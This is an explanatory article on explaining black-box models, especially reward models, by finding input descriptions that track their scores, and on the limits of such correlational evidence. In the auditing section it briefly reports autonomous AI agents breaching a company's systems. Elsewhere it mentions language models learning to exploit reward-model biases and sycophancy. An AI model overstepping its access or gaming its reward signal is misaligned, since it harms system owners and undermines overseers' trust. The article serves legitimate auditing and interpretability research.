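# Explaining a black-box model by finding input descriptions that track its outputs, and the limits of correlational explanation

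## What an explanation drawn from inputs and outputs can claim

Black-box explanation means explaining a machine-learning model from its inputs and outputs alone. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, using numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and no engineer writes the rules the network follows, so reading the weights reveals almost nothing about why one text gets a high score and another a low one. Some researchers study the arithmetic inside the network. Others collect many inputs, record the outputs, and look for a plain description that fits the high-scoring inputs better than the rest, such as "contains a list" or "mentions an official source".

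The finding "this model scores responses with lists higher" could describe the observed data, predict that adding a list will raise a response's score, or be a theory of what happens inside the network. It is easy to read such a finding as claiming more than the evidence supports. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations lead people to trust AI systems without good grounds.

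### A function and a description

The target model is whatever is being explained, written as a function f that takes an input x and returns a number f(x). *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same set-up for text and deliberately defines f broadly. It can be the probability that a language model gives to a particular word, or a model of how a patch of brain tissue responds to language. It can also be an activation, a number that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Recording an activation requires access to the inside of the network, but the explanation procedure needs nothing else from there.

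A description is a second function h on the same inputs, with h(x) = 1 if the description is true of x and h(x) = 0 if it is false. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) mostly uses a language model to decide whether a description is true of an input. A language model used this way is called a judge model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each description as a one-line program, which gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input. The term "judge model" also covers a language model that decides which of two outputs is better, and Wang and colleagues use one as a cheap substitute for human reviewers.

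Many of the experiments in this area concern reward models, which take a user's query and a response and return one score for how helpful the response is. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual way to read the scores. If two responses to the same query have scores r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer response 1 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point therefore means a probability of about 73%. Developers use these scores to train language models towards the responses that people like. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), if a score depends on superficial attributes, training can push the language model towards those attributes and away from quality.

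### Who explains models this way

Some developers of reward models use black-box methods even though they have access to the weights, because the methods carry over from one model to the next and give results in words. Wang and colleagues also want to catch flaws before anyone uses the reward model in a training run. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (pandering to the user) persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new problems, including a bias towards the style of particular language models.

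A standard bias test would not have found the new biases, because someone has to think of an attribute before measuring it. Madsen and colleagues describe a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer, and whose hiring process accepted only candidates with programming experience. No list of legally protected attributes includes programming experience, but a procedure that generates its own descriptions might find that the hiring process selects for it.

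Outside auditors mostly have to work from inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further, and various kinds of "grey" access fall in between. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators of the leading companies' models had only black-box access as of December 2025. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that companies resist giving more, citing trade secrets and privacy. Even black-box access is not guaranteed. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's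 offices conducting the only external investigation, and they could not query the main model involved.

Scientists may be unable to look inside a system because it is part of nature, rather than because a company legally restricts access. Singh and colleagues took models that predict how single voxels (small cubes of brain tissue in a scan) respond to language, and searched for descriptions of the text that drives each one. The descriptions for voxels involved social matters, such as family and relationships, more often than the descriptions for parts of BERT, an older language model. Singh and colleagues offer these descriptions as hypotheses about the brain, which seems right.

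*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that behaviour on the tested queries is a weak basis for explanation, because black-box methods often fail to identify which input features cause an output, and no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions.

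These positions don't conflict much, because how much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals when the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. But seeing the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in the response to some other input.

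### The procedure in outline

A researcher draws inputs from some population, called the input distribution, and runs the target model on them. A proposer, usually a language model, looks at examples with high and low outputs and suggests candidate descriptions. The researcher scores each candidate by how closely h(x) tracks f(x), selects the best, and checks them on held-out examples. The researcher then edits inputs to make pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the description holds, and compares the outputs. The proposer uses the results to revise the candidates for another round. Not everyone follows this order. Ravuru and Srivastava filter candidates statistically and edit inputs only for the candidates that pass, while Wang and colleagues use edited pairs to score every candidate in every round.

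### Three kinds of claim

An association claim is the weakest. It holds when the average output differs between inputs that fit the description and inputs that do not:

E[f(x) | h(x) = 1] ≠ E[f(x) | h(x) = 0],

where E stands for the average over a given input distribution. The evidence it needs is a sample from that distribution, large enough to rule out chance. Some philosophers of science have counted a relation of this type as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a "statistically relevant" explanation and point out the awkward part, which is that shark attacks would then explain ice cream sales.

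An input-effect claim concerns what happens when somebody changes the input. Write x₁ for a version of the input that fits the description and x₀ for a version that does not, with other properties the same in both. The claim is that

E[f(x₁) − f(x₀)] ≠ 0.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) treats explanation as estimating a causal effect, and describes it in the vocabulary of medical trials. The treatment is a concept, such as the ambience in a restaurant review, and the outcome is a classifier's prediction. The evidence is a set of inputs in which the concept has been edited, and some check that the edits changed nothing else. Black-box access to the classifier is enough to collect this evidence.

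A mechanism claim states the steps by which the network gets from x to f(x), so it needs evidence about those steps, which means recording activations and, better, altering them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims in a related way, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactual. It finds that researchers repeatedly report evidence of association as if it supported claims about interventions or counterfactuals. The ladder does not separate input effects from mechanisms, though, because it counts an edit as an intervention whether the researcher edits the prompt or an activation.

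Published terminology blurs the distinction between input effects and internal computation. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists "mechanisms" of reward models, such as redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, and filters them with counterfactual tests on the text. Under the definitions above, these are input-effect claims. They may well be correct about which features of a response move the score, but they leave open how the network computes it.

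### An invented example: lists and length

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, giving 1 to every long response and 0 to every short one. A researcher who does not know this collects 1,000 responses and sorts them by whether they contain a list.

| | Long (score 1) | Short (score 0) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List (400 responses) | 320 | 80 | 0.80 |
| No list (600 responses) | 180 | 420 | 0.30 |

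Having a list is strongly associated with scoring 1. The mean score is 0.80 with a list and 0.30 without one, and the correlation is about 0.49. The association also helps predict scores. Guessing 1 for every response with a list and 0 for every other response is right 740 times out of 1,000, compared with 500 for always guessing the same score.

But lists don't affect the score. The mean score is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, whether or not they contain a list. Adding a list to any response while trimming other text to keep the length the same doesn't change its score. Lists correlated with high scores only because responses with lists tended to be long in this batch.

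The association also depends on the batch as much as on the model. Suppose the next 1,000 responses come from an app where people mostly ask for shopping lists, and only 80 of the 400 responses with lists are long, against 420 of the 600 without. The mean scores are now 0.20 with lists and 0.70 without. Predicting scores from the earlier association would be less accurate than flipping a coin, even though the reward model has not changed.

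An input-effect claim assumes that other properties stay the same, so it has to specify what the edit held fixed. For example, appending five bullet points to a response just under the cut-off for "long" raises the score from 0 to 1 because the response is now long, but a careless researcher would record an effect of lists. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines the effect of a concept with all other concepts held fixed, but acknowledges that correlated concepts make this hard. If a person's race is deleted from a question, a language model may still infer it from the name.

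Real models show the same gaps. In a well-known collection of sentence pairs that people labelled for whether one sentence contradicts the other, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain "never". Ravuru and Srivastava note that this alone does not show that a BERT model trained on those pairs relies on the word. The odds are calculated from the labels, so they are less direct evidence about the model than an association with its outputs would be. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited 10 selected surface patterns of this kind out of the text, they found that 9 influenced BERT's predictions, but only 6 influenced those of RoBERTa, a similar model they trained on the same data.

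*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong biases toward certain formats, including lists, in many widely used preference models. Wang and colleagues tested a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, on responses rewritten with and without a list, with instructions not to change the length much. Over a broad mixture of prompts, the list had no detectable effect on the score (0.02 ± 0.14). On prompts that ask for a how-to guide, it added 2.30 ± 0.28, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% that the version with the list is preferred. So the effect of an input feature, too, holds for some population of inputs and may vanish in another.

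Even if "is long" predicts the invented model's score in every batch, and lengthening a short response past the cut-off always turns a 0 into a 1, two quite different networks could be producing the scores. Network A counts the tokens (the words or word fragments in which a language model reads text) one by one and compares the total with the cut-off. Network B works without counting. Many language models attach a position number to each token, and B compares the last token's number with the cut-off. For a response of 700 tokens, A's total and B's last position are both 700. The two networks give the same score to every possible response, so no choice of inputs can distinguish them.

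Examining the activations would distinguish the two networks. A's activations contain a total that rises with each token, and B's do not. If a researcher overwrote the position number on the last token of a long response with a 3, B's score would fall to 0 and A's would stay at 1. The explanation "it counts tokens" is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to A. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to stop the reward model from favouring long responses, since the input effect is enough to identify what to fix. It would matter a good deal to an engineer who plans to change how the network numbers its positions.

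## How candidate descriptions are generated

A researcher can't test a description that nobody has proposed. In the invented example, someone who thinks of lists but never of length could run any number of tests on lists and still not find the right answer. Researchers used to propose the descriptions themselves. *RewardExplainer* describes one such earlier method, which alters responses along attributes that people defined in advance. People measure what is easy or obvious, and so miss what would have surprised them. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, calls this a "streetlight" effect, after the person who looks for lost keys only where the light is shining.

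### What the proposer sees

A proposer can work from the highest-scoring inputs alone. In the first step of Singh and colleagues' method, a language model reads the phrases that produce the highest outputs and briefly summarizes what they share. Low-scoring inputs may share it too. For example, if every response in a batch is in English, "is written in English" fits the ten highest-scoring responses but doesn't explain why they scored higher than the others.

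Showing the proposer a high-scoring group next to a low-scoring group removes that problem, because it has to return a difference between them. *RewardExplainer* generates its candidates from differences between higher-reward and lower-reward responses. The drawback is that someone has to sort the inputs into groups, which discards the differences within each group.

Other proposers see each example with its own score or label. HypoGeniC, a method from 2024, gives a language model a task prompt and labelled examples, then asks for new candidates based on the examples that the current candidates got wrong. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), the proposer sees only the inputs, not the outputs, and returns properties that might matter.

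In the remaining approach, the language model comes last. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a long list of numbers as a few active features out of a large set, first processes every input. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares these features to "tags" on each text. A statistical model then picks the features that predict the output, and a language model looks at examples of each chosen feature and names it.

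### Proposing and verifying

The language-model version of the contrast method goes back to Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They look for a phrase s that is true more often of one collection of texts, D₁, than of another, D₀. One of their uses is to let D₁ be the inputs that trigger an artificial neuron and D₀ the inputs that don't. A description here compares two texts, so h_s(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ "more s" than x₀. The aim is to maximise

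CA(s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)],

where x₁ is a random text from D₁ and x₀ a random text from D₀.

The proposer was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so each prompt held five texts from each collection. Five random texts might not show the difference, because the collections can overlap. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and used its confidence to find representative texts. They made three pools (the 5% of texts the classifier was most confident about, the top 20%, and all texts), drew ten random sets from each pool, and generated two completions per set, for a total of 60 candidates.

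A second language model, the verifier, then checked every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, answering questions such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It answered each question twice, with the texts swapped the second time. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the estimate for one pair is

½[V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1].

A verifier that gives the same answer both times contributes ½, the average score from flipping a coin. The system returns the five candidates with the highest average scores.

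Neither model had been trained to do this, so Zhong and colleagues compiled 302 descriptions with GPT-3's help, ranging from "loves school" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 wrote texts to fit them, crowdworkers removed the texts that didn't fit, and Zhong and colleagues used the rest to fine-tune (train further) both models. The test used 54 classification tasks for which people had already described one of the two classes. Zhong and colleagues rated the generated descriptions without knowing which system had produced them, and counted the best of the five for each task.

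| Proposer | Verifier | Same meaning | Close | Correlated, but different meaning | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Yes | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, 13 billion | Yes | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning, 13 billion | Yes | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning, 13 billion | No | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| Fixed list of the training descriptions | Yes | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 |

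If "same meaning" and "close" count as success, the smaller GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of tasks alone, 31% with the verifier, and 61% with both the verifier and fine-tuning. The larger model reached 76%. So much of the improvement came from checking the candidates on more data, without changing the proposer.

In one case the system's description was better than the human one. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues reread the original paper and found that the sentences did come from those sources.

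They also ran the system on a collection of spam and ordinary messages, and it returned "has a higher number of hyperlinks" for the spam. To test whether links affected a model trained on the collection, they gave it ten of their own research messages containing links. The model classified all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. The test is small, but unlike the difference between the two classes, it is evidence for an input-effect claim.

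### Giving the proposer a goal

Two collections of texts usually differ in many ways, and the user may care about only a few. If the user asks how high-scoring and low-scoring essays differ in writing style, "achieves higher scores" is valid but useless because it doesn't describe style. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the two-stage design but added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. The proposer again produced 60 candidates. A validator model judged how often each was true in the two collections, and the system kept only those for which a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

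One test of whether stating a goal helps used 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, two collections of text differ in two respects, and the goal mentions only one of them. For example, one collection might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal concerns topic, "is in English" counts as wrong, even though language separates the collections more cleanly than topic does.

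| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (an older model) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The goal and the validator both helped, but even the best combination failed on almost three-quarters of the problems. The system's answer counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference, not just similar.

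Zhong and colleagues also assembled 675 real problems, containing 4.4 million texts. On a sample of 100 of these problems, they rated 79% of candidates as relevant when the proposer knew the goal and 52% when it didn't. The full run produced 3,296 descriptions, such as that customers of Air Canada's low-price division more often mention a lack of legroom. Having human judges check them all would have cost too much, so the team checked 21 on texts the system had not used. Thirteen passed, at a threshold where fewer than 10% of accepted descriptions should be false. The team chose the 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so their pass rate is a poor guide to the other 3,275.

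Giving the proposer a goal may exclude differences that an auditor needs to know about but didn't ask for. The artificial problems, for example, penalise a proposer for reporting a difference in language when the question was about topic. Similarly, a developer who asks which signs of expertise a reward model favours might never learn that it also favours lists. It therefore seems wise to run the proposer both with and without a goal.

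### Searching first and naming afterwards

A prompt that holds only a few texts leaves out most of a large dataset. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) address this by not using the language model for the search. Their method, HypotheSAEs, needs a set of texts and one number for each. In their experiments, the number recorded clicks on a headline, the stars in a review or the party of a speaker, but it could also be a target model's output.

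An embedding model first turns each text into a vector e, 1,536 numbers that jointly encode its content but mean little individually. The embedding model is separate from the target model, so the method still needs only black-box access to the target. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites e as a vector z of roughly a thousand features, almost all of them zero, and tries to rebuild e from z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)),

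ê = W_dec z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the squared error ‖e − ê‖² small, without using the black-box model's outputs. Because only a few features can be active for each text, each feature tends to represent one recognisable property.

Next, a regression predicts the outputs y from the table Z of all the texts' features, by choosing the coefficients β that minimise

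(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where N is the number of texts. The second term adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues adjust λ until the number of features left equals the number of descriptions they want. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model could do the selecting, so a researcher can bring in other known properties of the texts at this stage. In the invented example, a model that already contained "is long" would have no use for a list feature.

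The method first uses a language model at this stage, to name each remaining feature. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then names a property that the first ten have and the others lack. For example, Movva and colleagues report the name "mentions being surprised or shocked" for a feature that responded to headlines such as "What They Found Was A Big Surprise". GPT-4o makes three attempts per feature, a cheaper model marks whether each name applies to each of 200 texts, and the method keeps the name that best matches the feature's activity.

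A name that matches its feature closely should predict the output nearly as well as the feature does, and Movva and colleagues prove a version of this. Let Z now be 1 when a particular feature is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the name, and let the output Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation S(Z) is the gap between the average output when Z = 1 and when Z = 0, ignoring its sign. Then

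S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, with δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}.

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the name. Suppose the feature separates outputs by 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, 5% of texts activate the feature, and 5% fit the name. Then δ is about 0.105, so the name must separate outputs by at least 0.30 − 0.105 = 0.195.

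The guarantee is loose in practice. The names had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84. Taken at face value, that allows a loss of 0.16 or more, and 14 of the 15 descriptions that were significant for headlines had a separation of 0.16 or less. The main evidence for the method is therefore how the names perform on held-out data.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares methods that each produced 20 descriptions for each of three datasets. It counts the descriptions that still significantly predicted the outcome on held-out texts when all 20 were included in one regression. HypotheSAEs had 45 out of 60, and its best variant without a sparse autoencoder had 30. HypoGeniC had 20, and the other two rival methods had 24 and 23. HypotheSAEs processed 114,000 speeches from the US Congress in 18 minutes for $1.29, whereas HypoGeniC took nearly ten hours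 and cost $11.02 on only 20,000 of them.

The comparison with HypoGeniC wasn't quite even, because HypoGeniC used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to propose candidates, while HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to name its features. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the language model rather than the method.

### Known and unknown concepts

Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025, the year HypotheSAEs appeared. Two large evaluations found them worse than simple methods at detecting a given concept in a text, and one also found them worse at steering a language model towards a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority. In *Position*, which shares authors with HypotheSAEs, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that these results concern concepts that somebody has already specified. When a researcher wants to detect a known concept, such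 as whether a text mentions dogs, an autoencoder can only lose information that the original activations contained. Finding out which property of the texts predicts the output requires a long list of specific candidates, which the simple methods are less well equipped to supply.

They add that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. A feature that misses half the texts about dogs makes a bad dog detector, but it can still suggest "mentions dogs" as a candidate description. The researcher can then ignore the feature and have a judge model label the texts directly. These labels can filter out bad suggestions, but they can't recover a property that no feature picked up.

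Plain prompting may now work as well as sparse autoencoders. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the two approaches at describing how two language models' responses differ. Its autoencoder method closely follows *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It counts how often each feature is active in each model's responses, and a language model then names the features with the largest differences. An improved prompting method performed about as well and typically returned more abstract differences.

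An abstract description such as "is more cautious" may cover many inputs that a dozen narrow descriptions would miss. But narrow descriptions are easier to edit into or out of a text, and they include things that few people would think to ask about. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* lists corrupted characters in a model's responses as one of the differences it found. Neither comparison used a reward model as the target, so it isn't known which approach would find more in that case.

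### Whether to show the outputs

HypoGeniC's descriptions did slightly better than those from HypotheSAEs on one measure, predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews. But one of its most predictive descriptions was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* points out that this more or less restates the rating. The equivalent for a reward model would be "is a helpful answer". Movva and colleagues think HypotheSAEs explores more widely because it builds its features before using the outcome.

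That is plausible, but the comparison can't settle it because the two methods differ in too many other ways. HypotheSAEs' own list for restaurants also includes an obvious description, "mentions dissatisfaction or criticism of service, staff, or management". Any search for the best predictor will favour near-restatements of the output, however the candidates are generated. Hiding the outputs also wastes tests, because a proposer that can't see which inputs scored highly has to guess what matters, and every wrong guess still has to be tested.

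A prompt can also show the proposer the outputs without revealing what they measure. The 2022 system's prompts used only the labels "group 0" and "group 1", so the proposer had to rely on the texts alone. A proposer told that the outputs are helpfulness scores could instead rely on common beliefs about helpfulness.

Carlson's method puts candidates into words later than the others do. It tests around 10,000 unnamed features of a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and a language model names only those that pass, so nobody's expectations about a concept can affect whether it gets tested. The method can work with a few hundred texts. The features often already have names, but Carlson warns that these are usually poor on new kinds of data, so the language model writes new ones from the researcher's own texts.

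### Words or programs

A proposer that writes in ordinary language can express almost anything. An older study of the Congress speeches listed 300 short phrases that indicate a speaker's party. It found that "oil companies" was associated with Democrats, but not whether the speakers supported or opposed the companies. HypotheSAEs returned the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". Phrase counts alone predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding 33 descriptions raised the AUC to 0.74.

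The drawback is that a person or a model has to judge whether the description holds. Zhong and colleagues note that people from different backgrounds disagree about which sentences are "offensive", and that their verifier was less reliable at spotting hyperlinks than a simple rule would have been. In the 2023 experiments, the validator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human scores, which Zhong and colleagues call "informative yet unreliable".

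Ravuru and Srivastava's one-line programs avoid this, because running a program that looks for "http" takes almost no compute, even on a million texts. But no short program can recognise criticism of the oil industry in all its forms, so a proposer that writes only programs will return the word counts that best approximate it. A researcher can accept both kinds of description, with programs for length, links and lists and natural language for tone and argument.

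### What no later step can repair

Suppose a reward model adds ten points to any response containing a certain rare string. If none of the sampled responses contains it, the recorded scores are the same as they would be without the rule, so scoring the other candidate descriptions more carefully won't reveal the rule.

A property can also be present but too rare to notice. If 1% of high-scoring texts have it, and each prompt shows five random high-scoring texts, about one prompt in 1,000 will include two or more texts with the property. Over 30 prompts, the proposer has about a 3% chance of seeing such a prompt. Methods that process every text are more likely to find rare properties, but they too need inputs that contain them.

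In other cases, the data contain evidence of a property that is hard to describe. Zhong and colleagues cite Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can put into words. Sparse autoencoders can help researchers detect this problem, because a feature may predict the output strongly even though every name for it fits poorly. A researcher can also compare how well the embeddings and the descriptions predict the output. A large gap means that the descriptions are missing something, but it doesn't identify what. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are complete, since the embeddings may lack the property too.

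Finally, a system may never propose the right description, even when it is easy to state. Generating many candidates doesn't guarantee variety. The 2023 system sometimes repeated itself, returning both "mentions the staff being rude and unhelpful" and "mentions the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff", for instance. In the 2022 experiment, the right candidate was absent from the fixed list of 302 training descriptions that the verifier had to choose from. In 21 of the 54 tasks, the best result was a description that correlated with the right answer but meant something else. No other system had more than 10 such cases. An example of this error is "people needs shelter" for texts about earthquakes.

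If nobody proposed length as a candidate, "contains a list" would be selected in the same way. Adding lists while holding length fixed would then rule out lists as the explanation, and the researcher would have no other candidate.

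## How candidates are scored and selected

A proposer can return hundreds of candidates, and most of them will be wrong. The scores commonly used to choose among them favour different kinds of description.

### Measures of association

The simplest score is the difference in mean output:

D = E[f(x) | h(x) = 1] − E[f(x) | h(x) = 0].

In the invented example of a reward model that scores only length, D for "contains a list" is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Suppose ten of the same 1,000 responses contain a list of more than 50 items. All ten are long, so they score 1, while the other 990 average about 0.49. D for "contains a list of more than 50 items" is therefore 0.51, slightly higher than for "contains a list", even though the longer description leaves out 490 of the 500 high-scoring responses.

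Precision is the share of inputs fitting a description that have a high output, and recall, or coverage, is the share of high-output inputs that fit the description. The 50-item description has perfect precision and 2% coverage, so every input it fits has a high output, but it misses 98% of the high-output inputs.

Correlation takes both into account. For a description that is either true or false,

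r = D × √(p(1 − p)) / σ_f,

where p is the share of inputs that fit and σ_f is the standard deviation of the outputs, a measure of how much they vary. The square root is largest when half the inputs fit and shrinks towards zero as a description becomes very rare or nearly universal. The square of r is the share of the variation in the output that the description accounts for, which is 24% for "contains a list" and 1% for the 50-item list.

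| Description | Responses that fit | D | Precision | Coverage | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list | 400 | 0.50 | 80% | 64% | 0.49 |
| Has a list of more than 50 items | 10 | 0.51 | 100% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Is longer than one sentence | 950 | 0.53 | 53% | 100% | 0.23 |

The third description, true of every response except 50 very short ones, has the highest D of all and is of almost no use.

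The odds ratio compares the odds of a high output with and without the property. For lists it is (320/80) / (180/420), or about 9.3. It stays the same when high and low outputs are sampled at different rates. If the researcher keeps all 500 long responses but only a fifth of the short ones, the precision of "contains a list" rises from 80% to 95% and D falls from 0.50 to 0.27, although the model is the same, while the odds ratio is still 9.3. But the odds ratio requires a cut-off between high and low outputs, and it doesn't measure coverage, so it is infinite for both of the other descriptions in the table.

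Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures on units inside neural networks. They took the correct description of each unit and either deleted half of its labels at random, which makes it too narrow, or added random labels until it fitted twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give the altered description a lower score. Precision gave a lower score to only 46% of the narrowed descriptions, and the difference in means to 60%. Recall gave a lower score to none of the broadened ones. Ordinary correlation passed both tests more than 99% of the time, and only four other measures passed both.

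The failures mostly involve rare properties. Suppose a model outputs 1 for the 2% of inputs that mention pets and 0 for everything else. Replacing "mentions pets" with a description that fits only half of those inputs lowers correlation from 1 to 0.70, but lowers D only from 1 to 0.99, because the missed cases are only about 1% of the inputs that don't fit the description. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the outputs, did badly on both tests because its value depends mainly on the many inputs that neither fit the description nor have a high output.

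Whether to rank candidates by correlation depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of three points, and a string found in one response in 1,000 adds ten points. The correlation is about 0.10, but adding the string would make almost any response win a comparison. D is more useful to a developer worried about a language model learning to exploit the reward model, while correlation is more useful to an auditor who wants to account for typical scores. Reporting D together with coverage serves both.

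All of these measures also require the property to vary. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which uses sparse autoencoders to describe data from people choosing between responses, separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those the annotators express. If both responses in every pair contain a list, the annotators' choices can't show whether they prefer responses with lists.

### Summarize and Score

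Summarize and Score, a 2023 method from Singh and colleagues, was an early attempt to automate scoring descriptions as well as proposing them. It splits a large body of text into trigrams (sequences of three words) and runs every distinct trigram through the target model. It then picks 30 at random from the 50 trigrams with the highest outputs, so that the result doesn't depend too much on the top few. GPT-3 writes five candidate descriptions from these 30.

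For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes 20 new sentences, ten that fit the description and ten that don't. The score is

E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)] / σ_f,

where Text⁺ stands for the sentences that fit, Text⁻ for the others, and σ_f for the standard deviation of the model's outputs on the original text. A score of 1 means that the fitting sentences raised the average output by one standard deviation. The method returns the candidate with the highest score.

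Singh and colleagues tested this on 54 artificial target models with known descriptions, such as "related to math". Each model embedded its input text and gave a higher output the closer that embedding was to the description's embedding. In one version of the test, the trigrams came from a different target's text collection, so they might contain few relevant phrases. In another, random noise three times as large as the outputs' normal variation obscured the ranking of the trigrams.

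| Setting | Correct with scoring | Correct without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant text | 88% | 75% |
| Text from another target | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy outputs | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most in the noisy setting, but the noise affected only candidate generation. Scoring used clean outputs, which a researcher studying a model that really is noisy wouldn't have.

With only ten sentences on each side, the score is also imprecise. If outputs vary as much on the synthetic sentences as on the original text, a useless candidate's score has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The best of five useless candidates would then score about 0.5 on average and exceed 1 about 6% of the time. The mean score for 1,500 brain voxels was 1.27, well above chance, but a score of 0.6 for a single voxel would be weak evidence for its description.

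Singh and colleagues also compared their method's descriptions of parts of BERT with descriptions that people had written for the same parts. The automatic descriptions scored higher 61% of the time and averaged 1.6, against 1.0 for the human ones. However, each automatic description was the highest-scoring of five candidates, whereas the human descriptions were not selected by score, so the comparison favours the method.

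Summarize and Score describes only what raises the output most. It can't describe what lowers the output or what distinguishes a middling input from a poor one. Using trigrams limits it further, because a three-word phrase can't be long or contain a proper list. Every trigram would score 0 under the invented reward model, so the method would have nothing to summarize.

Testing a description on synthetic sentences is a weak experiment. Somebody writes text to have a property and observes the output, which is closer to an input-effect test than sorting existing text would be. But the two sets of sentences may also differ in length, tone or vocabulary, which the procedure doesn't control. Oikarinen and colleagues add that tests on generated text favour descriptions that are too narrow. If a target responds to pets, the description "cats" will score as highly as "pets", because the comparison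 sentences never mention dogs.

Later methods measure association and test input effects separately. To measure association, they run a judge model over hundreds or thousands of whole texts from the input distribution, including texts with low outputs. They often fit all the candidates in one regression, as Movva and colleagues do. To test input effects, they edit existing texts so that fewer other features change.

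### What a judge model's mistakes cost

Calculating the scores above requires knowing which inputs fit each description. In practice, a judge model labels the inputs, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a description fits 10% of inputs, and the judge has 90% sensitivity (it recognises 90% of the inputs that fit) and 90% specificity (it rejects 90% of those that don't).

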